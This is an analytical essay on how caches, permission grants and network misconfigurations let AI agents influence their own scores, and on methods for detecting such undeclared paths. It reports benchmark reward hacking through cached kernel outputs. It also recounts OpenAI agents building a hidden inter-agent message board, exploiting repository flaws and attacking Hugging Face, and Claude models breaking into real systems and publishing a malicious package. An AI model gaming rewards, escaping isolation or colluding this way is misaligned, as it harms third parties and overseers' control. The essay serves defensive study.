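Whatever an agent puts into a cache can affect a score calculated hours later, in a different task or for a different agent. Four settings determine how far this influence reaches: an entry's lifetime (how long the cache keeps it), its key (the label the cache uses to find it), who may write entries, and who may read them. Two requests with the same key get the same result even if they differ in other ways.

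| What the cache does | Settings that matter most | Routine change that could open a path |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps something from one task for the next | Lifetime, key | Reusing a container to save start-up time |
| Carries something between runs that should be separate | Who may write, who may read | Replacing many small caches with one shared cache |
| Gives the scorer an old or planted result | Key, lifetime, who may write | Storing marks to save money |

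Shared disks, package repositories and the files in a reused container (the sealed-off space in which a program runs) can do the same things. In the earlier example, the shop's staff let the scoring service read the agent's cache by changing only the cache's list of readers.

### What one task leaves for the next

Suppose the shop's response cache keeps each answer for an hour, and staff want popular answers to stay longer. Many caches can restart the clock each time someone reads an entry. If reads arrive at random, r per hour on average, and the lifetime is T hours, an entry lasts on average

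(e^(rT) − 1) ÷ r hours

At four reads an hour, an entry with a one-hour lifetime now lasts about 13 hours. If staff then raise the lifetime to two hours, it lasts 31 days. The shop retrains its agent every night, so an entry that raises scores for the wrong reason could outlast about thirty versions of the model. It would be hard for the training job to link the benefit to the conversation in which the agent wrote the entry, so the incentive to write it might stay hidden. Later versions would still be trained on the inflated scores.

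If the cache key leaves out the model's version, customers of a new model keep receiving answers that the old one wrote. Suppose a live test compares two versions that solve 70% and 60% of cases on their own, and 40% of answers come from a shared cache, half of them written by each version. The versions then appear to solve 68% and 62%, so the test shows a gap of 6 points instead of 10. The training job may also reward a version for text it did not produce.

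In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by earlier trials. Anthropic's guide to building tests for agents recommends a clean environment for every trial, because leftover files and cached data can make several trials fail together or inflate the results.

A simple calculation shows how large such an advantage could get. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task, and makes ten attempts in the same container. Once one attempt succeeds, every later attempt finds the solution and copies it. The average pass rate is then

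1 − (0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7¹⁰) ÷ 10 ≈ 77%

The chance of passing all three of three attempts, a common measure of reliability, rises from 2.7% to 30%. The pass rate also rises from 30% on the first attempt to 97% on the tenth, whereas with clean containers it would stay at 30%. Training on these attempts would reward the agent for searching through old files.

An engineer who keeps containers running between tasks, to avoid starting a new one each time, could leave old data and state in place for the next task without changing the tasks or the tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist for test designers, and one item is to clear all old data and state before a new task starts. A separate item is to isolate the agent from the correct answers.

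Agents can also find answers in storage that the test's operator doesn't own. *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a study from Scale, examined agents that search the web while answering benchmark questions. The agents could find some of the questions and their answers on Hugging Face. After the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Other public sites may also hold answers, so blocking one site may not remove the whole advantage.

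### Cached results in scoring

The clearest cases of cached results inflating a score come from tests in which agents write GPU kernels, small programs for the graphics processors that do most AI computation. A kernel has to give the right output, and it scores better the faster it runs. Because a single run may take well under a millisecond, the test averages the time over many runs. A kernel can therefore do the work once and reuse the result in later runs.

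*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 235 such problems, reports that agents wrote programs that computed the answer during the correctness check, stored it, and returned the stored copy during the timed runs. The check and the clock both worked correctly, but the clock timed the return of a stored answer instead of the calculation that the check had tested.

The model in *CUDA-L1*, whose timing exploit appeared in the previous section, also learned to write programs that cached each output using the input's memory address as the key. When a new input arrived at an old address, the program returned the old output. The correctness check should have caught this, but it tolerated small differences, and a few wrong outputs fell within the margin. Speed was the training reward, so this is a documented path to reward through a cache. The exploit was possible because of the test's original design,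 not a later infrastructure change.

Sometimes the scorer itself reads an old result. KernelBench, an earlier benchmark, ran a reference program and then the agent's program, and read both outputs from the same memory region. According to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, code that computed nothing could pass because the reference answer was still there. Zhu and colleagues also cite this failure to clear correct answers from memory. They estimate that KernelBench overstated agents' ability to write correct kernels by 31 percentage points, but that figure comes from overly narrow test inputs, not leftover memory.

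Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had a related problem in February 2025 after announcing that its system made programs 10 to 100 times faster. The company later admitted that the system had sometimes bypassed the correctness check through a memory flaw in the code that ran the tests, according to Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). A later company paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of kernels that exploited loopholes in KernelBench to pass with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. We can't attribute that whole range to reused memory.

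A person's competition entry gives a better idea of how much caching alone can improve a score. In *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, a programmer describes submitting code that reused the result of a calculation done before the timer started. It scored 1.203 milliseconds, while the programmer's fastest version without stored results took 29.932 milliseconds. The output was correct and passed every numerical check, so the 25-fold improvement came entirely from when the work was done.

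*SOL-ExecBench* now has defences for each of the settings:

| Setting | Opening | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A result survives from the check to the timed runs | Several checks with fresh random inputs, and a cleared hardware cache before every timed run |
| Key | A memory address stands in for the input | New copies of the inputs, at an address that shifts on each run |
| Who may read and write | One submission's leftovers affect the next | A separate process for each submission |

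A program could still recognise an input by its contents, so a language model also reads every submission before it runs. People review any submission that could become the new standard for comparison.

One check that doesn't require guessing the exploit is whether a program ran faster than the hardware allows. The Stanford group gives the example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Nvidia H100 chip. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion per second, so no program that does the full calculation can finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds. Copying a stored answer would take only about 0.02 milliseconds at the chip's full memory speed, so a program that did nothing else could be caught for finishing too quickly. But a program that stored only half of the work could stay above the limit and pass. For operations that mostly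 move data, copying the answer takes about as long as computing it, so caching gains little.

Outside these benchmarks, a language model often scores the output. Suppose the shop adopts such a grader, finds it expensive, and caches its scores. Someone chooses the first 200 characters of the agent's reply as the cache key, assuming that replies that begin alike are alike. The agent uses ten standard openings, so the grader scores only the first reply with each opening, and every later reply with that opening gets the same score.

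If the agent solves 60% of cases, about six openings get a 1 and four get a 0. The average on the first day is 0.60, which is correct. That night, the training job makes the six successful openings more common. What happens next depends on the lifetime:

| How long the cache keeps marks | Cases solved on day two | Average mark on day two |
|---|---|---|
| Until midnight | 60% | About 0.60 |
| One week | 60% | Up to 1.00 |

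If the cached marks last longer than the interval between updates, training can reinforce the use of the six openings that happened to score well. With a lifetime of a week, a new version that uses only those openings gets full marks whatever the rest of the reply contains. If the marks expire at midnight, the new version has to earn them again. Building the cache key from the whole conversation would also prevent the problem, but it would save less money because few conversations are identical.

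### OpenAI's package cache, May to July 2026

The largest documented case of agents using shared storage began with an ordinary package repository. OpenAI ran its research models in isolated containers, and many tasks there required software packages. Downloading these from public sites would have given each container an outside connection. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company instead hosted its own copy of Artifactory, a package repository made by JFrog, to limit outside access and improve reliability. Many workloads logged in with the same credential.

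OpenAI meant most of these agents to have no contact with each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) points out that Artifactory does not isolate one user's activity from another's. An agent could notice which packages others were fetching, even before any agent tried to communicate.

On May 8, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent tried to get outside through Artifactory, a shared repository that was one of the few tools it had. It failed, but left a file in the repository. On May 12, an agent in another run needed a protein database file that it also couldn't reach, and left a note in Artifactory asking any agent that found the file to upload it.

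Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. The notes grew into a message board. The agents used it with the credential OpenAI had given them and did not exploit any flaw. At this stage, the board required only a place where agents in separate runs could write and read.

By May 26, agents had used a software flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, helped by information from the board. On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, used another flaw to gain administrator access to the repository. An internal team had noticed activity on the board and forbidden internet access in late May. A security alert on June 27 led responders to the board again, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

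Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. Staff investigated the next day, found signs of the administrator access and took the service offline. Over July 5 and 6 they revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. Evaluations resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), rebuilding the repository cleared the message board as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not yet know that the board existed or understand the significance of the agents' communication.

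By July 8 the agents had a new message board in Artifactory, where they wrote messages in the names of directories instead of in files as before. Wijk and colleagues found that this took only the minimal permissions an agent needed to install packages. Removing the shared credential had therefore not separated the agents, because as long as they could install packages from the same repository, they could leave messages there for each other.

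About 1,200 agents had used the new board by July 13. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents also tried to plant false material through Artifactory. Some built easier versions of their target programs in ExploitGym and seem to have got them into the cache. If ExploitGym had then loaded these versions, impossible tasks would have become possible. Wijk and colleagues never saw this succeed.

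The shared repository and the common credential were part of the original design, so the July rebuild, which was the reconfiguration in this incident, did not open the path between agents. It erased the board's contents and closed several routes, but agents in separate runs could still write to and read from a shared place. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents will use shared storage to get around isolation, but weaker evidence that a change of settings can create the opportunity. The model behind most of the July activity had also trained while the first board existed, and rebuilding a server does not change a model's weights. The section on reviewing changes discusses this problem.

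All of this happened in a research environment, with safeguards turned off so that OpenAI could measure what the models could do. OpenAI later tested how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. A shop's support agent would also have easier tasks and much less time for each. So the July numbers are a poor guide to how often such an agent would misuse a cache, although the shop's staff might well choose the same kind of shared repository for the same reasons.

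### Impossible tasks and what the agents gained

None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others. Some of the unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. Agents also work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to join the board, so it is difficult to tell how much of the pattern comes from the difficulty itself and how much from the extra time.

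An agent has little reason to abandon honest work with an 80% chance of success for a side route with a 5% chance, but if honest work can't succeed, the side route offers its best chance of scoring. Giving a score of 0.3 for correctly reporting that a task is impossible would make reporting the better option, since the side route earns only 0.05 on average.

Infrastructure changes can also affect what an agent does without adding any new connection. A stricter network rule or a broken tool can make a task impossible, leaving existing side routes as the only way to score. The task of May 8 was impossible because the agent had no internet access and the files it needed were online. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but reports that unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it difficult to guarantee that every task can be solved as intended.

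During training, agents sometimes earned reward by bypassing the intended way to do a task. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It gained access to where the library was stored, copied the original and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine to change the time, and also earned reward. This kind of probing became more common during one training run, as the first section mentioned.

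The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant during that run, but the serious kind, such as sharing data that should have stayed separate, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit began with training on an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents is useful, and spread to situations without the tool. We would expect these increases if training reinforced these behaviours, but they come from one run, with no comparison run in which the reward was absent. OpenAI says only that the reinforced probing "may have contributed" to what the model did in July.

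The July effort did not improve the evaluation score. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to submit a piece of secret text called a flag. Within hours of starting the new board, agents had a general way to obtain the flags by cheating. But some had read the benchmark's published description and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. They spent days trying to defeat this check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the flags alone would have been enough.

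The agents were therefore pursuing a path to reward that they believed in but that did not exist in OpenAI's system. This fits Ward and colleagues' result that an agent's intentions depend on the causal diagram it believes in. A reviewer with a perfect diagram of the scorer would have seen that attacking Hugging Face could not increase the agents' reward, and so could have missed the danger.

Individual scores also don't explain some of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, to collect information for the others. Some had little of their budget left, or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face often recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task, but they expected the research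 into cheating to be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

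## Permission changes

When staff grant a permission to an identity, such as a login or a group, every program that uses that identity receives it. Usually someone requested it for one program, but the others get it too, including old ones whose developers assumed that certain tables or machines would stay out of reach. Their code has not changed and nobody retests them, but they can now read more rows, write to more places or contact more machines. At OpenAI, many workloads shared one login for the package repository, so each had all of that login's permissions.

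Removing a permission can also change a program's results. Suppose the shop's scoring service loses access to the table of complaints. If the database returns an error, someone will probably notice. If it returns an empty list, the service finds no complaints and marks more conversations as solved. The agent then loses no reward for answers that make customers complain.

### Effective access

A list of direct permissions shows what an identity may read or write by itself. Effective access is everything it can reach through chains of grants. For writing, a chain can contain three kinds of step:

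- from a member to its group, whose permissions it shares
- from an identity to anything it may write
- from a file or table to any program that reads it and acts on it

Suppose the shop's scoring service computes each mark from an outcomes table, and only the feedback form on the website can write to that table. Over a few months, staff approve these requests:

1. The import program may write to the outcomes table, so that feedback given by phone also counts.
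2. Members of the support group may put files in the folder that the import program loads every evening, because they take the calls.
3. The agent's login joins the support group, so that the agent can read the group's help pages.

| Grants in force | How far the agent's influence reaches |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | No further than before, because the agent is outside the group |
| 1 and 3 | The support group, which cannot write to the folder |
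| 2 and 3 | The folder and the import program, which cannot write to the outcomes table |
| All three | The outcomes table, and so the score |

With all three in force, the agent can leave a file in the folder that records a phone call in which a satisfied customer said the problem was solved. The import program copies this into the outcomes table:

agent → support group → folder → import program → outcomes table → score

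The permissions on the outcomes table still list only the feedback form and the import program. The path opens when the last of the grants is made. If that grant is the agent's group membership, the ticket for it refers only to help pages.

If honest answers score 0.70 on average and a false phone record turns any mark into a 1, false records add an average of 0.30 per conversation. But if the training job reads the marks at eight in the evening and the file is imported at nine, the false record arrives too late to affect the update. It would arrive in time if an engineer swapped the two jobs to spread the load.

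Effective access often includes more than an agent can change at will. For example, the import program might reject any record without a call number from the phone system, which would stop the chain there. As with the path criterion of Everitt and colleagues, a complete list of steps can rule out influence but can't prove it. Even 100 grants contain 161,700 sets of three, so checking combinations by hand is impractical.

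### Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025

There appears to be no published case of a deployed agent reaching its own score table through a chain of permission grants. However, a permission change at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, altered the input to a machine-learning model. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account on the day of the resulting outage.

Cloudflare has a model that gives each request a bot score, which customers can use to block automated visitors. The score is based on a set of the request's traits, called features. The model reads the list of features from a file that a database query rebuilds every five minutes. The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name, but it didn't specify which database the table was in.

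This had worked because users who asked for a list of columns saw only those in a database called "default". The tables there gave access to data stored across many machines, in underlying tables in a second database called "r0". Users could already reach r0 indirectly, but its columns did not appear in their lists. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare takes down half the internet* also notes that the queries for the feature list had covered only the tables in "default".

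To make the database safer, Cloudflare's engineers wanted each query across the machines to run under the account of the user who had started it, instead of a shared system account. They could then apply limits and permissions to each user separately, and one user's bad query would be less likely to disrupt the others. As part of this work, at 11:05 UTC they made the users' existing access to r0 explicit. The lists then also included the columns in r0, so the unchanged query returned duplicates.

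The software that routes Cloudflare's traffic reserves memory for up to 200 features. The model normally used about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit. Doubling 60 would have given only 120, and Cloudflare says the number of rows more than doubled but doesn't give the exact count. The company was moving customers to a new version of its proxy, the program that handles each request. The new version crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The old version kept working but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors.

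The engineers were applying the permission change to the database cluster gradually, and a query produced a bad file only if it ran on an updated part. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again. Internal errors don't usually cause this pattern, so the team suspected an attack. An attack seemed more likely when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. If half the cluster had been updated and each query ran on a random part, a useless fix would have seemed to work half the time.

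Eventually every part of the cluster had the new permissions, and the failures became constant. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31, but Cloudflare did not stop producing the bad files until 14:24. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

The outage shows that a permission change meant to improve security can alter a model's inputs through an undeclared dependency. The change did not give the model a path to reward. In Cloudflare's account, the bot scores did not influence the grant, the query or the file, and a longer list of features did not benefit the model.

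The file was hard to overlook because it crashed Cloudflare's proxies. If the list had grown to 190 features, it would have stayed within the limit, and the model would have run on duplicated inputs without an obvious failure. The zeros from the old proxy are also a worrying precedent for a training pipeline, because it kept returning a number that other programs could use. Cloudflare now plans to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as it checks users' input. That should catch duplicate rows, but a file can have the right format and size and still contain the wrong data.

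A similar query in a scoring service could open a path to reward. Suppose the shop's service collects customers' verdicts from every table called "feedback" that it can read, and has only ever found one. The agent keeps notes in a working database that also has a table called "feedback". Staff then make the service's access to the working databases explicit, and the service starts averaging the verdicts from both tables. If a customer answers "no", the conversation should score 0, but a "yes" in the agent's table raises the average to 0.5. The agent's permissions have not changed, so a review of them would find nothing new.

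### Anthropic's tests with an open connection

Network rules are permissions too, since they determine which machines a program can contact. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a much longer assessment. The incidents occurred across seven test runs, and a wider automated search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

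In each test, the model had to break into a machine built for the exercise and retrieve a flag, as in ExploitGym. The instructions told it that it had no internet access, but Irregular, which built the test environments, had left the connection open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests. The fault was therefore in the original set-up rather than a later routine change, but the incidents show what can happen when actual access differs from what everyone believes it to be.

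In one test, the model's own container was connected to the internet. In another, the model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack, which had their own access. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials it found during the exercise. Checking only what the model's own machine could contact directly might have missed indirect routes like these.

Anthropic considered Mythos 5's case the most serious. The model published a malicious package in a public software repository. The repository removed it within an hour, but fifteen outside machines had already installed it. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's.

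In the other two incidents, the model had lost its target. An internal research model was working as intended until the test environment shut down the target machine at its 24-hour time limit. The model searched for the machine and broke into another organisation's system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but a second misconfiguration had disabled the command to do so. It tried to quit seven more times during the run.

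Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with instructions that let it end an impossible task without penalty. The model ended the task every time, within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.

Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. The connection let the models reach real systems, but it is less clear that it gave them a path to reward. Neither the company with the similar name nor the strangers' systems that the other models entered held the flag. Mythos 5 expected its fictional target to install the package. That might have worked, and Anthropic isn't sure whether the test's designers had intended that solution. None of the runs that Anthropic describes in detail ended with the flag. As in the attack on Hugging Face, some of the models were following paths to reward that they wrongly believed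 existed.

### What the models' behaviour added

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that they were in a simulation and appeared to believe it. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and identified two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete the task.

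The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed individual results from the run to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised signs of a real system in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to publishing the package, with and without added evidence that the internet was real. The evidence raised the share of replays in which the model's reasoning mentioned that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in roughly 45% of replays either way. Telling the model plainly that it was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by that route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

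Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was allowed to attack it, because the site was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name. Anthropic tested this by adding different information to the transcript:

| Information added | Replays in which the model accessed the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real and years old | 67% |
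| A banner on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly just reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

These replays began partway through a run, so the model's earlier actions may have influenced the results, but the difference between the second and third rows is large. This model treated being able to reach a system as a reason to think it was authorised to use it. If other agents reason in the same way, staff who grant more access than a task needs will also change how the agent interprets its task. The shop's agent might see the import folder among its permissions and assume that filling in phone records was part of its job.

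In simulated environments, the rate of severely harmful behaviour varied widely between models. Given an impossible capture-the-flag task and a way out of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right whenever they concluded that the environment was fake.

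Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning in training. Mild forms of it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards were not directly encouraging it. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it rewarded only accepting failure. It later regretted releasing a version trained without these tasks, which it had chosen partly because employees found it more usable. In a later experiment, training on a broader set of such tasks reduced biased reasoning.

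Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that some training runs accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It traced the fault to several misconfigurations in its training environments but doesn't say which settings were wrong or why, so this isn't a documented permission change. Still, the fault connected something the model wrote to the process that updates it, unlike Cloudflare's outage and the open internet connection.

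Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify a sandbox's isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that the task can be solved. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies after someone changes the permissions, but a claim about access becomes false, and an agent that discovers this has to work out what else in its prompt is untrue.

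## Finding paths nobody declared

In several of the incidents so far, the people running a system did not know about a connection within it. Anthropic and Irregular believed that their tests were offline, and Cloudflare's engineers did not expect that granting access would lengthen a model's list of features. Engineers can look for such connections by tracing which programs read what other programs write. They can also make a small change in the live system and check whether the reward changes, which works even without a map of the system's connections. If both methods miss a path and the agent learns to use it, comparing the agent's reward with a separate measure of quality may still reveal the path.

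### Comparing the graph before and after a change

To build the graph, engineers draw an arrow from each program to everything it writes, and from everything it reads back to the program. By following the arrows, they find everything downstream of the agent's outputs and everything upstream of the reward. A new arrow from u to v opens a route exactly when

u is downstream of the agent, and v is upstream of the reward

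This check would have flagged the change when the shop's staff let the scoring service read the cache, because the new arrow ran from the cache, which the agent writes to, to the scoring service, which computes the agent's reward. If several arrows appear at once, engineers have to search the whole graph again, because the arrows may open a route only in combination, as the shop's three permission grants did.

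The search should list every arrow that lies on some route, so that engineers can compare the lists from before and after the change. Checking only whether a route exists would not reveal a new one, because the intended route always exists. An arrow that disappears can matter too, as when the scoring service loses access to the table of complaints. The search takes little compute, because it follows each arrow at most once. Jha and Aydin's *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (2026) reports that Meta's graph of data flows has billions of connections.

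The arrows are much harder to get right. Configuration files and permission lists give a declared graph, which contains only what someone wrote down. InfoQ's *How Netflix Maps Thousands of Microservices in Real-Time* (2026) describes a graph that Netflix builds from observed traffic instead. It combines logs of network connections, measurements that programs report about their own calls, and traces that follow individual requests from service to service. Netflix had found that slowly updated maps were useless when teams released new code several times a day, and that a wrong map was worse than none because it misled engineers during incidents.

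The network logs must be corrected before they can be used. When one program reaches another through a load balancer, the logs record a connection from the first program to the load balancer and another from the load balancer to the second program, but not which program was talking to which. Suppose 20 programs each call a different service through the same load balancer. The logs are compatible with 400 connections, of which only 20 are real, so an uncorrected graph would contain many false paths to reward. Netflix's software joins the separate hops into direct connections. *Retrofitting Service Dependency Discovery in Distributed Systems* (Landau, Blanken and colleagues, 2025) identifies the rewriting of network addresses along the way as another obstacle to an accurate graph.

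Traffic shows that two programs exchange data, but not what happens to it afterwards. Data lineage, the record of where data comes from and where it goes, provides some of that information. Meta built its lineage system to control the use of personal information (Meta, 2025). In the company's example, a person's religion passes from a dating profile to a log, then to a training table, and then into a model that recommends matches. The system finds the last step by reading the training job's configuration. For web services, it analyses the code and compares samples of the data entering and leaving a program.

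| Source of arrows | What it shows | What it leaves out or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Connections, even between programs that report nothing | What one program asked the other for |
| Programs' own measurements | Which function a program called | Programs that don't report |
| Request traces | The actual route of a request | Requests outside the sample |
| Code analysis | Flows that the code could produce | Includes code that never runs |
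| Comparing data in and out | Data that a program copied | Data that a program transformed |

The last row describes a serious weakness for this purpose. If a program receives "Atheist" and logs "Atheist", Meta's system treats the match as strong evidence of a flow. If it receives a list of two religions and logs the number 2, the evidence is weak because nothing matches. A scoring service takes in a conversation and produces a 1 or a 0, so the evidence for the link that matters most here is weak. Meta's search tool stops at weak links and leaves a developer or an automatic rule to decide whether to continue. The approach is also slow to set up, since cataloguing the company's data took several years before lineage could work.

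Traffic with no matching declaration may come from an undeclared consumer, like the engineer who reads a convenient log. A permission with no traffic may be unused, or it may be used too rarely to show up in the traces. If the traces cover one request in 1,000, a connection that carries five requests a day has only a 14% chance of appearing in a month of traces. Even an unused permission should stay in the graph, because the agent may use it later.

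Even a complete record of reads and writes leaves out some of the paths described earlier. Swapping the order of the import job and the training job changed no arrow, but it decided whether a false phone record arrived in time to count. Raising the autoscaler's target added no read or write, but it connected long answers to higher scores through delay. Engineers could also draw arrows through shared processors and queues, but in a busy data centre these would connect almost everything to everything. The record also leaves out what people do, since no program logs when a customer gives up or when a support worker retypes the agent's reply into a form.

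### Adding noise to detect feedback

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, developed a test for feedback that doesn't require anyone to guess its route. They considered a program that repeatedly makes predictions about the same items while other programs act on those predictions. For example, a search engine might feature results that a model predicts to be news. Featured results get more clicks, and if the model uses clicks as evidence of news, its next prediction for those results will be higher.

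Let y be today's prediction for an item and z[y] tomorrow's prediction if the model publishes y today. Let z[∅] be tomorrow's prediction if the model had never published anything. Wager and colleagues define

feedback = z[y] − z[∅]

Only one of these two outcomes happens, so nobody can observe the difference directly. Comparing today's predictions with tomorrow's doesn't help, because an item that looks like news today will probably look like news tomorrow with or without feedback. Switching the model off would reveal z[∅], but other software may depend on the model.

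The solution is to publish y + ν, where ν is a small random number that the system draws separately for each item. Nothing else is related to ν, so if tomorrow's predictions depend on it, the published predictions must have affected something that the model later read.

In the simplest case, feedback is proportional to the published prediction, with slope β. The noise then adds βν to tomorrow's prediction:

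z[y + ν] = z[y] + βν

A regression of tomorrow's predictions on the noise estimates the slope:

estimated β = covariance(z, ν) ÷ variance(ν)

With n independent items, its standard error is approximately

s ÷ (σ√n)

where s is the spread (standard deviation) of tomorrow's predictions and σ is the spread of the noise. If s is 1 and σ is 0.1, the standard error is 10 ÷ √n. Suppose engineers want a true slope of 0.1 to be four standard errors, so that they would see an estimate at least two standard errors above zero about 98% of the time. They need a standard error of 0.025, which means that √n is 400 and n is 160,000.

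| Slope to detect | Spread of noise | Spread of outcome | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 160,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 640,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 40,000 |

The last row shows an improvement that has no downside for users. Today's prediction is usually a good guide to tomorrow's, so Wager and colleagues subtract the expected value and analyse only what remains. If today's prediction explains three quarters of the variance, the remaining standard deviation is half as large and the test needs a quarter of the examples.

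Increasing the noise also reduces the number of examples needed, but it makes the published predictions worse. In *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale*, Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager (2015) simulated a year of weekly predictions for 100,000 items, with a true slope of 0.3, and used the estimated slope to correct each week's predictions. With a noise spread of 0.1, the early predictions were about as inaccurate as with no correction, though they soon improved. A spread of 0.7 worked well. At 1.3, the predictions started out poor and did not become any more stable later.

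They also give an example in which an undeclared consumer starts such a loop. One team's model predicts whether a search has commercial intent, partly from the cost of clicks. The advertising team starts fetching more ads for searches with high predictions, which makes clicks cost more and raises the next predictions. To detect this, the first team must secretly add the noise and publish only the noisy predictions. A program that still read the original values would not respond to the noise, so the test would miss any feedback through it.

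### Feedback that jumps

Real feedback is rarely proportional. If the advertising team acts only on predictions above a threshold, the effect jumps there and is flat elsewhere. Wager and colleagues therefore replace βy with an unknown function f(y). They first estimate μ(y), the average of tomorrow's predictions among items whose prediction today was y. Then they fit f to the differences from that average:

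z − μ(y) = f(y + ν) − f̄(y) + remaining error

Here f̄(y) is the average of f over the noise that the system might have added to y. If f is a smooth curve plus a jump at a known place, an ordinary regression can estimate it.

Each noisy prediction shows only how f changes between nearby values, so the analysis has to build the whole curve from many small comparisons. These can't determine the curve's overall height, so Wager and colleagues set the average feedback to zero. The analysis would therefore miss feedback that raised every prediction by the same amount.

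The pilot study examined a classifier used by a search engine. Engineers were about to connect it more closely to other predictive systems and worried that this might create harmful loops, so the study is a good match for the kind of change discussed here. The researchers worked with about 100,000 examples from historical logs instead of adding noise to the live system. They used half the examples to fit the classifier and added artificial feedback to the other half. Each of half a dozen rules increased an input by a random amount if it was already high and the previous prediction was positive. The simulation ran for five periods with a noise spread of 0.1.

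The estimated curve had roughly the right shape, including the jump at zero, although the fit wasn't perfect. The test was demanding because the artificial rules broke the assumption that feedback depends only on the published prediction, but it was made easier by the researchers knowing where to look for the jump. The method also recovered the feedback accurately in six further simulations, including one with no feedback. These results show that the calculation works when feedback exists and the data are plentiful, but not that anyone has found an unknown loop in a running service.

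### Adapting the test to an agent

Nobody appears to have published a use of this test on a language-model agent, so applying it here is an inference. The agent's outputs would replace the published predictions, and later rewards would replace the later predictions. Engineers would randomise some harmless feature of the outputs and check whether later rewards depend on it.

Features that customers never see are the most informative. Suppose the shop randomly labels each cache entry "closed" or "resolved". If scores later differ between the two labels, something in the infrastructure has carried the label to the scoring service. A visible feature, such as the length of an answer, is harder to interpret because customers may find longer answers clearer. But if the effect of length on the score grows on the day staff raise the autoscaler's target, the resulting change in delay is a likely cause.

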